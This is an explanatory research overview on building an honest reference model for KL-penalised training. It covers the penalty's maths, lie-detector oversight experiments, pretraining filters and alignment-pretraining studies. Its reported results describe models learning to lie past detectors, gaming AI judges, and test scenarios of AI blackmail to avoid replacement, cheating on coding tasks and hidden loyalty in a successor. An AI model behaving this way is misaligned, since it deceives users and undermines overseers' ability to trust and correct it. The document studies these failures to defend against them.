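# Building an honest reference model from pretraining data choices and label-free elicitation

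## What is an honest reference model, and why build one without human honesty labels?

An honest reference model is a fixed language model that developers trust to say what it believes and use as an anchor while training another model. Training penalizes the second model for moving away from the anchor. If the anchor seldom lies, this penalty discourages the second model from lying, even when the people or programs that grade its answers miss the lie. The method depends on the anchor's honesty, but it doesn't include a way to get an honest anchor.

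Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues any text it is given in a similar style. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, each answer receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The reward may come from an automatic checker, from people, or from a second model trained to predict what people prefer.

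### The KL penalty

A model trained to maximise a learned reward tends to exploit the reward's errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives this as the reason why reinforcement learning from human feedback usually includes a KL penalty, a training term that grows as the model's output probabilities diverge from those of a reference model. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) traces the penalty to Jaques and colleagues, who in 2019 proposed keeping a copy of the initial model so that training could not move the outputs too far from it and produce gibberish. These references, which were not chosen for their honesty, are most often instruction-tuned models, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), though an earlier checkpoint from the same training can also be used.

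Write P(y) for the probability that the reference gives to an answer y on some prompt, Q(y) for the probability that the model in training gives to it, and r(y) for its reward. Training looks for the Q that maximises

average reward under Q − β × KL(Q, P), where KL(Q, P) = Σ Q(y) log( Q(y) / P(y) ).

The KL term is zero when P and Q agree, and it grows quickly when Q puts weight on answers that are unlikely under P. The number β sets the strength of this penalty.

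The best Q has a simple form, which *EXACT* (2026) derives in a few lines. The probabilities Q(y) must sum to 1, so the derivation adds a multiplier λ for that constraint and sets the derivative for each answer to zero:

r(y) − β ( log( Q(y) / P(y) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0.

Solving for Q(y), and choosing λ so that the probabilities sum to 1, gives

Q(y) = P(y) × exp( r(y) / β ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of P(y) × exp( r(y) / β ) over all answers. The objective is strictly concave, so this is the only maximum. Training therefore tilts the reference towards high-reward answers, and β controls how steeply.

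Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, one honest and one a lie, and the lie fools the grader into giving it 1 more reward. With β at 0.5, the tilt multiplies the odds of lying by exp(1 / 0.5), or about 7.4. If the reference lies 10% of the time, the optimum lies about 45% of the time. Moving from 10% to 45% adds 0.35 to the average reward and 0.20 to the penalty. Lying every time would add 0.90 to the reward and 1.15 to the penalty, so the optimum lies only some of the time. With the same grader and β, a reference that lies 1% of the time gives an optimum that lies about 7% of the time.

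| Reference lies | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 | Optimum at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 45% | 94% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 7% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 13% |

How often the policy (the model in training) lies therefore depends heavily on the reference's own rate of lying, as well as on β. A weak penalty can undo most of the benefit of a good reference. At β = 0.2, even a reference that lies once in a thousand answers leads to a policy that lies about once in eight. Only a reference that never lies is safe at every β, because the optimal policy gives no weight to answers the reference never gives. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that, as β shrinks, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward answers among those the reference supports.

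The reference also has to stay fixed. Some developers periodically replace it with the current policy, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k such rounds have the same optimum as a single round with β divided by k. In the example above, two rounds at β = 0.5 take the 10% reference to 86% lying. The equivalence applies only to the optimum. In that paper's experiments, resets reached a much better true reward than a smaller β did, so the path of training also matters.

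### Honesty, truthfulness and accuracy

Honesty means saying what one believes, whether or not the belief is correct. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia and answers "Sydney" is honest but wrong. Truthfulness means saying what is true. The same model would be truthful but dishonest if it answered "Canberra" only because the user seemed to want to hear it. Accuracy is a score on a set of questions. A model that matches the answer key on 80 capitals out of 100 has an accuracy of 80%, but you can't tell from the score whether the other 20 answers were mistakes or lies.

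Not all authors distinguish honesty from truthfulness. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines honesty as giving correct answers, which is truthfulness. The difference matters for a reference model because training for correct answers can, at best, make the model right on questions where somebody knows the answer. An honest model would also report what it has worked out on questions that nobody else can settle. Researchers have not agreed on what it means for a model to believe something, but a workable definition of its belief is the answer that its own information supports and that it would give if nothing in the situation favoured a different one.

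By this standard a base model is neither honest nor dishonest by default, because it doesn't consistently write as one speaker. Pretraining teaches it to predict text written by chemists, novelists, advertisers, fraudsters and people who were mistaken, so how often it lies depends on the kind of document the prompt resembles. For example, a base model that predicts well will usually continue a laboratory report with a careful account and a phishing email with a lie. When it is used as P in the formula, it gives some weight to deceptive answers on many prompts, and the reward can then multiply that weight.

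### Where human labels run out

Training the reference model on answers that people have labelled honest or dishonest is unreliable because labellers cannot see what the model believes. They judge whether an answer looks true, so they can give an honest mistake and a lie the same label, and they label a lie as honest if it looks true.

People also make systematic errors when they judge answers, and these do not average out. *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists limited attention, cognitive biases and flawed reasoning among the sources of such errors. UK AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* argues that a reward model trained on flawed judgements can learn to routinely approve subtly wrong or manipulative answers. That page gives no measurements, but Wen and colleagues (2025) found that training on human feedback can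 favour convincing answers with factual flaws, a result cited in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026).

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard mathematics problems, with a smaller, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judging each solution. The team used the correct answers only for measurement. The judge's reward kept rising, while the share of correct solutions peaked at about 73% and then fell, and the judge's verdicts tracked correctness less and less. A model trained directly on the correct answers peaked at about 77%. Because the judge was a model, the result applies to human labellers by analogy, which Kenton and colleagues draw for models that become more capable than their overseers. Without the correct answers, a developer would have taken the rising reward for success.

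The problem is worse for long tasks. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post on the same experiments, that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, far too many for quick human judgement. They also suspect that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training process prevents it. A KL penalty towards an honest model is one possible safeguard.

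### What happened when a lie detector did the checking

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested a way to stretch a small supply of good labels, called SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors). Careful, expensive labellers mark a few answers as truthful or deceptive, and those labels train a lie detector, which then screens all the other answers. The answers it flags go to the expensive labellers, and the rest go to cheap labellers, who tend to prefer a plausible lie. The scheme therefore still rewards lies that get past the detector.

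To study this, Cundy and Gleave used language models to write DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 dialogues. In each, a system prompt supplies facts and a user asks about them, followed by one answer that is true to the facts and one that contradicts them. In one dialogue, an app has shown unsuitable content to under-age users, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened; the deceptive answer denies it. The lie detector was a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, using 5% of the data. Simulated labellers gave an undetected lie a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. Under the study's choice rule, they prefer an undetected lie to the truthful answer about 73% of the time. They prefer a detected lie about 12% of the time, according to the follow-up study (the original paper prints 5%).

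Cundy and Gleave then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these preferences with two algorithms. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes its own answers, so it can explore. DPO learns from the fixed pairs of answers and explores very little. GPT-4o, used as an automated judge, counted the lies in the results and agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

With GRPO, the outcome changed sharply with the detector's true positive rate, the share of lies it catches. When that rate was below roughly 70 to 75%, the trained model lied in more than 85% of its answers, and the detector missed nearly all of those lies. In a run with a detector that caught 95% of lies, the model lied in 8% of its answers. With DPO, models also lied more as the detector weakened, but their lying rate had no abrupt jump and stayed under 25% at realistic detection rates.

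With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, lying fell towards zero as Cundy and Gleave raised the KL strength β. When β was under 0.05, about 90% of answers were lies that the detector missed, and at the smallest values the answers collapsed into a single template about "initial reports". With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, β made much less difference. Cundy and Gleave attribute the honesty in that case to the reward model, which had seen too few undetected lies to learn to score them highly. The β values do not carry over to the worked example, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group of answers, but the results agree with the formula's prediction that staying close to the reference limits lying when lying is rewarded.

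Cundy and Gleave built that reference by fine-tuning the starting model on the preferred answers, some of which were lies. By the rewards above, about 30% of the preferred answers are lies when the detector catches 70% of lies. Yet a policy held tightly to this reference hardly lied, which suggests that the reference had kept most of the starting model's honesty. The starting model was a chat model that Meta had already trained to be honest, and Cundy and Gleave warn that results may differ with another kind of model. They also used a single synthetic dataset, with a fixed rule in place of real labellers. They advise keeping strong regularisation towards a trusted, honest reference, but a developer would first need to build that reference.

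*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a larger-scale follow-up, adjusted β during training to keep the KL divergence near 0.15. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. Fine-tuning without the costly labellers did not raise deception by a statistically significant amount, although the detector still needed their labels. When the detector's training data differed from the fine-tuning data, false alarms rose to impractical levels, so the labels have to cover the kind of question at issue. Even with a cap on divergence, the result still depends on the reference model. If the cap applies to the whole answer, a divergence of 0.15 is enough to go from 10% lying to about 30%, or from 1% to about 10%.

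### Where a reference would come from

Buhl and colleagues describe a setting where such a reference would be useful. They imagine an AI system that does research inside an AI company on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Developers start from a pretrained model and train it by debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a judge rules on small parts of the argument. The safety argument depends on the error rate staying low and not drifting during deployment. Buhl and colleagues do not propose a KL penalty, but a reward for correct answers leaves much of the system's behaviour undetermined. *Unexploitable search*, a later post on the same research programme, gives the example of an AI that offers sound advice on experiments but never mentions what the researchers have overlooked.

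A commenter on *Unexploitable search* preferred a KL penalty towards a model that imitates how a human would continue the same work. An author of the post replied that this ties the system to human ability and needs a continuing supply of human work, and said that a penalty towards a base model would be good to have as well. The commenter was wary of using a base model because it might be scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims), and if it weren't, it might be much less capable than people.

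Developers might avoid both objections by changing what the base model learns or how they get answers from it. They can filter deceptive text out of the pretraining data so that the model has little of it to imitate. They can keep the deceptive text but tag it, so that the model learns to recognize deception and developers can later ask for text without it. Or they can leave the data unchanged and use unsupervised elicitation, which searches for a mutually consistent set of answers in the hope that these reflect what the model believes.

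## Which text counts as deceptive, and can a classifier find it?

Developers who want to filter deceptive text out of pretraining data have to decide which text to remove, then find it among hundreds of millions of documents. Text is deceptive if its author wrote it to make readers believe something the author thinks is false. Scams fit that definition, but sincere mistakes, stories about liars and articles about deceptive AI don't. A filter might still target any of those three, and a model could learn something different from each.

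### What a filter might target

A model that learns to predict phishing emails, such as one that falsely claims to come from a bank and asks for a password, learns both the false claim and how to make it convincing. The position paper *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (Raza, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) argues that models reproduce misinformation mainly by learning persuasive patterns such as hedging, false presuppositions and invented citations. A model trained on phishing emails also learns that a writer in this situation lies, which is the most damaging lesson for a reference model.

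Propaganda can add deceptive text in bulk. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to get into language models' training data than to reach human readers. It cites an audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false narratives in about a third of their responses. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a dataset of state media articles, cites a study that found Chinese state-coordinated media in training corpora. In that study, further pretraining on this material made models more favourable to the Chinese government. Both results concern what models claim, so they don't show that the models learned to lie.

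Many false statements come from people who believe them. Someone who posts that you must wait 24 hours before reporting a missing person is usually repeating a common misconception. In 2021 Lin, Hilton and Evans built *TruthfulQA*, a set of questions that invite such misconceptions. They used the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that a model gives because they are likely in its training text. On this account, a model can become less truthful as it gets better at predicting text. Whether it also becomes less honest depends on what else it has read. If it has seen only the misconception, it is mistaken. But if it has also seen the correction, and its own information supports the correction, it is saying something it doesn't believe when it repeats the misconception because the prompt looks like a forum post. Removing falsehoods that their writers believed could therefore help with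 a model's honesty as well as its truthfulness.

Fiction and history depict deceit without deceiving the reader. Iago lies to Othello about Desdemona, but Shakespeare doesn't mislead the audience, and a historian describing the Allied deception plans before the Normandy landings tells the reader what was false. A model can learn from such text how deceit works, what it leads to and how people discover it, but it also learns to write lies like Iago's. The rest of the play normally makes clear who is lying, so the model can connect the lie with a liar, whereas a scam email rarely includes that context.

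Text about deceptive AI systems ranges from science fiction to technical papers on AI safety. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) proposes that a model can absorb statements about AI systems and later act on them when a prompt casts it as an AI assistant, and its experiments give this idea some support. If the idea is right, an honest article warning that AI systems may deceive their users could make a reference model worse. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025), an Anthropic study, suggests that future work could remove documents that encourage AI deception and research papers that describe effective strategies for it.

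This last target is a topic, so a list of words can find most of the text about it. Tice and colleagues used one list for general discussion of AI and another for intelligent non-human characters mentioned with negative sentiment, such as the computer HAL 9000. Together the lists flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. That is a lot of text to remove for one topic, and much of it presumably has nothing to do with deception.

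### How a filter for a whole corpus works

The most fully documented filter targets biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2026, first released in August 2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues used it to try to keep a model from learning facts that bear on biological threats. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of about 410 million web documents for pretraining and a smaller midtraining set.

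Their filter starts with a blocklist. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on threat-related biology, then checked whether each term on its own was relevant to the threat. The team kept a term only if the threat-related papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in a collection that also held general biology papers. This left 6,178 terms. Documents with two or more of these terms go on to the next stage, and the rest, about 92% of pretraining documents, pass without further checks. Looking up words takes so little computation that this step needs no specialised chips.

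The next stage is a classifier, a small language model called ModernBERT-Large that the team fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. It scores each flagged document from 0 to 1, and developers remove those that score above a threshold they choose. O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0105, so that even a low score was enough for removal, and removed about 5% of the midtraining documents. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed 2.02%. The whole pipeline added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

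Developers then have to replace what they took out, or the filtered model will train on less text than the model it is compared with. O'Brien and colleagues used documents that the blocklist flagged but the classifier cleared, which kept the amount of scientific text roughly constant. Tice and colleagues repeated random samples of the text they had kept. Chen and colleagues started with a larger pool of text.

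The blocklist alone caught 98% of the threat-related documents in a test set, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were threat-related. O'Brien and colleagues tried the blocklist with and without the classifier at each stage of training. They tested the models on questions about threat-related biology, where guessing would score 25%, and on four tests of general ability.

| Filter in pretraining | Filter in midtraining | Threat-related biology | General ability |
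|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 30.4% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 30.5% | 57.4% |

The blocklist alone removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents, but lowered general ability by only about half a point. The apparent gains in the other two filtered rows come mostly from a single word-prediction test, so they are weak evidence that filtering helps. In a blog post on its study, *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI concluded that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much.

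Chen and colleagues had a similar aim for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and had no labelled documents to start from. To make a test set, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer harmless science questions and a version without the usual refusals answer weapons-related ones. They scored several classifiers on these answers by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged documents that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful documents that get flagged) and has a maximum of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written description of harmful content, scored 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94.

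Running the large model over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so the team tried it as a second check after the small one. Together they slightly raised the trained model's score on weapons questions, which the filter was meant to lower. The small classifier alone cut that score from 33.7% to 30.8%, removing a third of its margin over guessing, with no significant loss on general tests. Chen and colleagues suspect that their synthetic test documents differed from real web pages. If so, the F1 scores predict little about how a filter works on a real corpus, even for a well-defined topic. The team also read samples of flagged text and found that they matched the target, but this checks only precision and can't show what the classifier missed.

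### Why deception is harder to label than a topic

Whether a document is deceptive depends on what its author believed and intended, and the text may not show either. By contrast, a reader can usually tell from the text whether a document explains how to culture a pathogen. Suppose two people write identical advertisements for a herbal cure. One believes in the cure and the other knows it doesn't work. Only the second advertisement is deceptive, but a classifier that sees only the text must give both the same score. At best, it can estimate how often people who write such text believe it.

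In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) tested how much a text shows about whether its writer is being deceptive. They asked people to write persuasive arguments for a given statement and to report whether they believed it. In later rounds, the writers reported their belief before and after writing, in case arguing had changed their minds. An argument counted as deceptive if the writer didn't believe the statement, whether or not the statement was true. Earlier research had linked lying to features such as fewer first-person pronouns and less concrete detail. None of these features had a statistically significant correlation with deception in the new texts, in German or English.

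Classifiers did no better. Velutharambath and colleagues tried models built on those features, fine-tuned language models, and chat models prompted to judge the author's intent. Several performed well on older collections of lies but close to chance on the new ones, which suggests that they had learned quirks of how researchers gathered the older texts. The chat models tended to call most texts truthful, and larger versions had the same bias. Their stated reasons relied on factual correctness, even though the prompt gave more weight to intention. Asking them to reason step by step biased them towards calling texts deceptive instead.

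These were short arguments (about 90 tokens on average in English), written on request by people with nothing at stake. Real scams contain more clues, such as a forged sender or an urgent demand for payment. A classifier may well find scams, but by recognising their genre, much as the biology filter recognises a topic. It would be weakest on deceptive text that looks like ordinary writing, such as a company report that hides a loss or a paid review that poses as a customer's opinion. An AI assistant that lied would probably write something closer to this kind of text.

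### What a good classifier would remove

Even an accurate classifier removes mostly honest text when deception is rare. Suppose 1% of 1,000,000 documents are deceptive, and a classifier has 95% recall and 95% specificity. It flags 9,500 of the 10,000 deceptive documents and misses 500. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 990,000 non-deceptive documents, which is 49,500. Only 16% of the 59,000 documents it flags are deceptive.

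A second classifier could check the flagged documents, as in the biology pipeline. If it were equally accurate and its errors were independent, it would confirm 9,025 of the deceptive documents and 2,475 of the others. But two classifiers trained on similar labels tend to make similar errors, so the gain would be smaller than this. The models did roughly as well as a coin toss on the belief-labelled arguments. A classifier with that accuracy would leave the share of deceptive text unchanged, however much text it removed.

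| Classifier | Documents removed | Deceptive share of those removed | Deceptive documents left | Deceptive share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 95% recall and specificity | 59,000 | 16% | 500 | 0.05% |
| Two in sequence, independent errors | 11,500 | 78% | 975 | 0.10% |
| Coin toss | 500,000 | 1% | 5,000 | 1% |

The biology filter shows the same pattern. The blocklist flagged 8.42% of pretraining documents, but only 0.94% also scored above 0.5 on the classifier. Roughly eight of every nine documents that the blocklist alone would have removed scored no higher than 0.5.

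Losing 5% of a corpus to false alarms would be a problem because the lost documents wouldn't be a random sample. The honest documents most likely to trigger a deception classifier are fraud warnings, court reports, exposés and novels with a liar in them, which are also the text most likely to teach a model to recognise deception. Removing single tokens instead of whole documents is one way to lose less of this text.

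Deceptive text falls from 1% to 0.05% of the reference model's corpus, a factor of about 19. The model would be a far better anchor if its rate of lying fell by a similar factor, but that rate also depends on the prompt, so it may not fall along with the share of deceptive text.

### Attempts to filter deceptive text

No developer appears to have published both a classifier for deception or falsehood and the results of running it on a pretraining corpus. The closest case is the propaganda filter that Bergmanis and colleagues built for TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. They removed websites on public and custom blacklists, including Russian state-controlled outlets under EU sanctions. The remaining Russian text still contained propaganda, so they grouped the documents into 200 clusters by shared words and dropped clusters whose keywords related to geopolitics,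 history, war or LGBT issues. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

The blacklist relies on what investigators and regulators know about a source, which is evidence about intent that the page itself may not contain. Filtering by cluster uses topic as a substitute for intent, so it removes a sincere Russian essay on medieval history along with a fabricated story about Ukraine, and it misses propaganda on any other subject. Bergmanis and colleagues justify the cluster filtering by citing the scale of Russian state manipulation of the web. Their aim was to keep falsehoods out of the model, which a filter can do without making the model less willing to lie.

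*Building Safer AI from the Ground Up*, a blog post written as a course project, proposes something closer to a real deception filter. An existing language model would score each document for deceptiveness. Developers would delete documents with high scores and have the model rewrite those with middling scores to be more honest. The post estimates that this would cost about 4.3% as much as training a model like GPT-3. Its author wrote code to score and rewrite documents but trained no model on the resulting data. The evidence above suggests that the scoring would be the weak point, since chat models asked to judge deception relied on whether a statement was true.

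### Where the classifier's labels come from

Filtering is an appealing way to build a reference model partly because nobody has to label the model's answers as honest or dishonest, but it still relies on human judgement at an earlier stage. O'Brien and colleagues used papers that subject experts had already sorted into threat-related and general biology, in a project that cost over $200,000. Language models then produced more labelled examples by rewriting the papers as lectures, exams and articles, and labelled about 75,000 web documents directly. Chen and colleagues used a model to generate their test documents, but people had written the questions and the description of harmful content.

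Using language models to multiply human labels gives poor labels for deception. Velutharambath and colleagues note that people are bad at spotting lies because they tend to assume that others are truthful, so researchers usually ask writers to disclose their own lies. Language models share this bias, so they would multiply the errors too.

Labelling pretraining documents has two advantages over labelling a model's answers. First, web documents have human authors, and for some of them there is evidence beyond the page, such as a fraud conviction, a retracted paper or a leaked memo. No comparable evidence exists for a model's beliefs. Second, most web pages don't adapt to the filter. In the lie-detector experiments, training rewarded the model for lies that got past the detector, and the model learned to tell them. A deceptive document that gets past a pretraining filter adds a little to what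 the model imitates, but no reward makes such documents more common. Operations like the Pravda network are an exception, because they have a strong incentive to learn what the filter misses.

Labels based on outside evidence are also biased, because they cover only lies that were caught. A classifier trained on them learns what failed deception looks like, so the text it leaves in the corpus will include lies that nobody has noticed.

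## Does filtering pretraining data make a model more honest?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that removes deceptive text from pretraining data and measures how often the model lies. The nearest evidence concerns text about AI. When Tice and colleagues removed most of that text, their model chose fewer actions in written scenarios that went against its developers' intentions, such as deceiving them. Adding text about well-behaved AI systems helped much more. But in a later test on a larger model, the benefit of the added text faded on tasks that didn't resemble it.

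### Four models that differ in what they read about AI

Tice and colleagues trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models. They trained each one on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion more in midtraining, a short final stage of pretraining on longer and better documents. Midtraining also included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, to teach the models the format of the later test. Training one model from scratch to finished assistant cost about $35,000 in computing time.

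The first model trained on the unfiltered data, and the second on data filtered with a blocklist to remove text about AI. The other two trained on the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, written by language models, that made up about 1% of the tokens. One model's documents described AI systems that faced a hard choice and took a misaligned action, and the other's described AI systems that took the aligned action in the same situations. The documents included mock research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts and film summaries, and each explained why the AI rejected the alternative.

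The test had 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its own successor. It can give the successor the goals its developers specified, or it can make the successor loyal to the AI's own values while appearing to follow the specification. The prompt told the model that it was an AI, and it answered with a letter. The team averaged the results over eight versions of the prompt, half of them with the options in reverse order.

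Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles, essays and podcasts, and the synthetic documents retold their scenarios. The other 1,503 came from a textbook. The team wrote no documents for these, so they test whether an effect carries over to new situations.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
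| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering lowered the rate at which models chose the misaligned action on both the article questions and the textbook questions. The misaligned documents raised that rate only on the questions they were written around. The aligned documents lowered it almost as much on the textbook questions as on the article questions. A model trained on filtered data and the aligned documents chose the misaligned action 4% of the time on each set.

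Some of the gap between the first two models may come from the test itself. Because the team averaged over both orders of the options, a model that always picked the first option would score 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest position bias, so part of its 45% may come from that bias. The team also trained only one model per condition, so its error bars cover changes in prompt wording but not variation between training runs.

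The gain from aligned documents may also be narrower than it looks. In a side experiment, Tice and colleagues added about 880 million tokens of public-domain fiction rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These stories helped far less than the scenario documents. They suggest the main reason may be that the scenario documents closely resemble the test questions. The textbook questions partly address this worry, but the same model wrote them in the same two-choice format.

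### What survived post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO on about 270,000 pairs of answers. Tice and colleagues also trained variants that received the synthetic documents late, either only in midtraining or only in an extra billion tokens at the very end, half of which were synthetic. The next table gives rates of misaligned choices on the article questions. In its last column, the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) told the model to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

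| Training data | Base model | Post-trained, no system prompt | Post-trained, honest-assistant prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Misaligned documents in midtraining only | 67% | 45% | 42% |
| Misaligned documents at the end only | 74% | 46% | 43% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
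| Aligned documents in midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| Aligned documents at the end only | 1% | 15% | 9% |

Post-training improved the unfiltered model but not the filtered one, so without a system prompt the benefit of filtering shrank from 14 points to 4. When the system prompt said only "You are an AI assistant," the benefit was 10 points, because the unfiltered model chose misaligned actions 41% of the time while the filtered model stayed at 31%. This fits the team's idea that calling a model an AI brings out what it learned about AI in pretraining.

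The model given misaligned documents throughout training ended up better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to target in post-training, as other researchers have proposed for toxic text. The same documents did lasting harm when they were introduced late, and the team has no clear explanation for why.

Without a system prompt, adding the aligned documents at the end achieved about nine-tenths of the reduction that adding them throughout training achieved, and adding them in midtraining achieved about half. A developer could therefore get part of the benefit by training an existing base model on perhaps half a billion additional tokens of synthetic text. Filtering can't be applied this way, because an existing base model has already been trained on the text that a filter would remove.

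Neither filtering nor adding aligned documents reduced general ability much. Across seven standard tests, the post-trained unfiltered model averaged 49%, the filtered model 48% and the models with aligned documents 45% to 47%. But more extensive post-training may reduce misaligned choices as much as adding aligned documents does. OLMo 3, an open model of similar size, chose misaligned actions 15% of the time without a system prompt, though its pretraining data also differs from that of these models.

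### What the filter removed, and what the test measured

Tice and colleagues wrote the blocklist by hand and tuned it on 529 labelled documents, aiming to catch all 230 that showed AI systems or other non-human minds in conflict with people while removing less than 10% of the corpus. Some terms, such as "Skynet" or "large language models", removed a document on their own. Otherwise, to be removed, a document had to mention something like a robot along with a negative word such as "dangerous" or "deceives". Because the blocklist targeted AI and not deception, it removed an article about a university discussion of ethics in military AI but would have kept a phishing email that didn't mention AI.

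In the test, the model chose between two written options, so it never had to lie or pass up a chance to lie. In one question about honesty, developers ask an AI to play along with a training process that rewards impressive but inaccurate answers, and the AI must decide whether to exaggerate. Other questions are about sharing computing resources with other AI systems or deferring to people when the AI's confidence is low. Questions related to deception and honesty are among the most common, but Tice and colleagues report rates only for the full article and textbook sets, not separately for these questions.

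A model could also choose the honest option on this test and still mislead a user in conversation. Tice and colleagues describe the test as measuring how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave, and they acknowledge that it captures leanings, not whether a model carries out misaligned acts. A KL penalty instead depends on the probability that the reference gives to each full answer it might write.

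If the base models' rates were rates of lying, the policy in the earlier worked example, with β at 0.5, would lie 86% of the time with the unfiltered model as its reference, 77% with the filtered model and 42% with the model trained on aligned documents. The scenarios are designed to elicit bad behavior, so rates on everyday questions would presumably be lower. Still, filtering lowers the base model's rate only from 45% to 31%, which is far too small a drop to make the filtered model a safe reference.

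### A larger model and a test of actual deception

In March 2026 Korbak, Raymond and colleagues reported a follow-up in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*. They started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model. They fine-tuned one copy on 340 million tokens of the aligned documents from the earlier study, a second on the same amount of the misaligned documents, and a third on neither. They then post-trained all three for reasoning, which included reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other questions with checkable answers. They left out safety training so that it would not hide or amplify the effect of the documents.

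As expected, the model trained on aligned documents did best on the original two-choice questions, and the model trained on misaligned documents did worst. Compared with the earlier study, the gaps between the models were smaller, and all three chose the aligned action much more often. The gaps were smaller still on the textbook questions, which are less similar to the documents.

The team also ran seven tests in a chat setting, one of which comes much closer to measuring lies. It used real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, that OpenAI selected because they reliably drew deceptive replies. Each model wrote the next reply, and another model read its reasoning for signs of deception. The model with aligned documents did about as well as the one with misaligned documents, and neither did worse than the model without extra documents. If imitating honest fictional AIs made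 a model more honest, the models trained on the two sets of documents should have scored differently.

The aligned and misaligned documents gave clearly different results on only two of the seven tests. The aligned documents did better on a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone who plans to replace it, while the misaligned documents did better on a benchmark of concern for people's long-term well-being. On both tests, the model did better with either set of documents than with none. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making AI alignment a more prominent topic for the model, regardless of how the AI in them behaved.

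The agentic tests, in which models act over several steps, included chances to break rules secretly and coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. The three models' average results on these tests did not differ significantly.

This experiment did not filter any data, so it leaves open whether the modest benefit of filtering would hold up in a larger model. It also tried only one kind of document, and 340 million tokens may have been too few. OpenAI notes that such documents might instead make a model better at recognising tests without making it better behaved. A reference model might keep more of the effect, since a developer could use it as the anchor before any reasoning post-training. But the effect was already weakening on the textbook questions, and users' questions look even less like stories about AI systems in data centres.

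The result fits an earlier view from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that pretraining affects a model's alignment much less than post-training does. A commenter saw one exception, which they thought very unlikely, in which pretraining makes a model clever enough to avoid trying out the behaviour that post-training is meant to reinforce.

### Removing a fact and removing a disposition

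Filtering works best on specialised facts. Few documents explain how to culture a particular pathogen, and a model trained on none of them will struggle to work out the method. The biology filter described earlier lowered its models' scores towards chance, which is the intended result for a filter that targets facts.

Lying is a tendency that requires almost no special knowledge. To lie about the date of a meeting, a model only needs to know the right date and any other date, so no filter can remove the ability. Filtering might change how often the model predicts a lie as the likely continuation, but having no preference would not be enough, because a model equally likely to lie or answer honestly would lie half the time.

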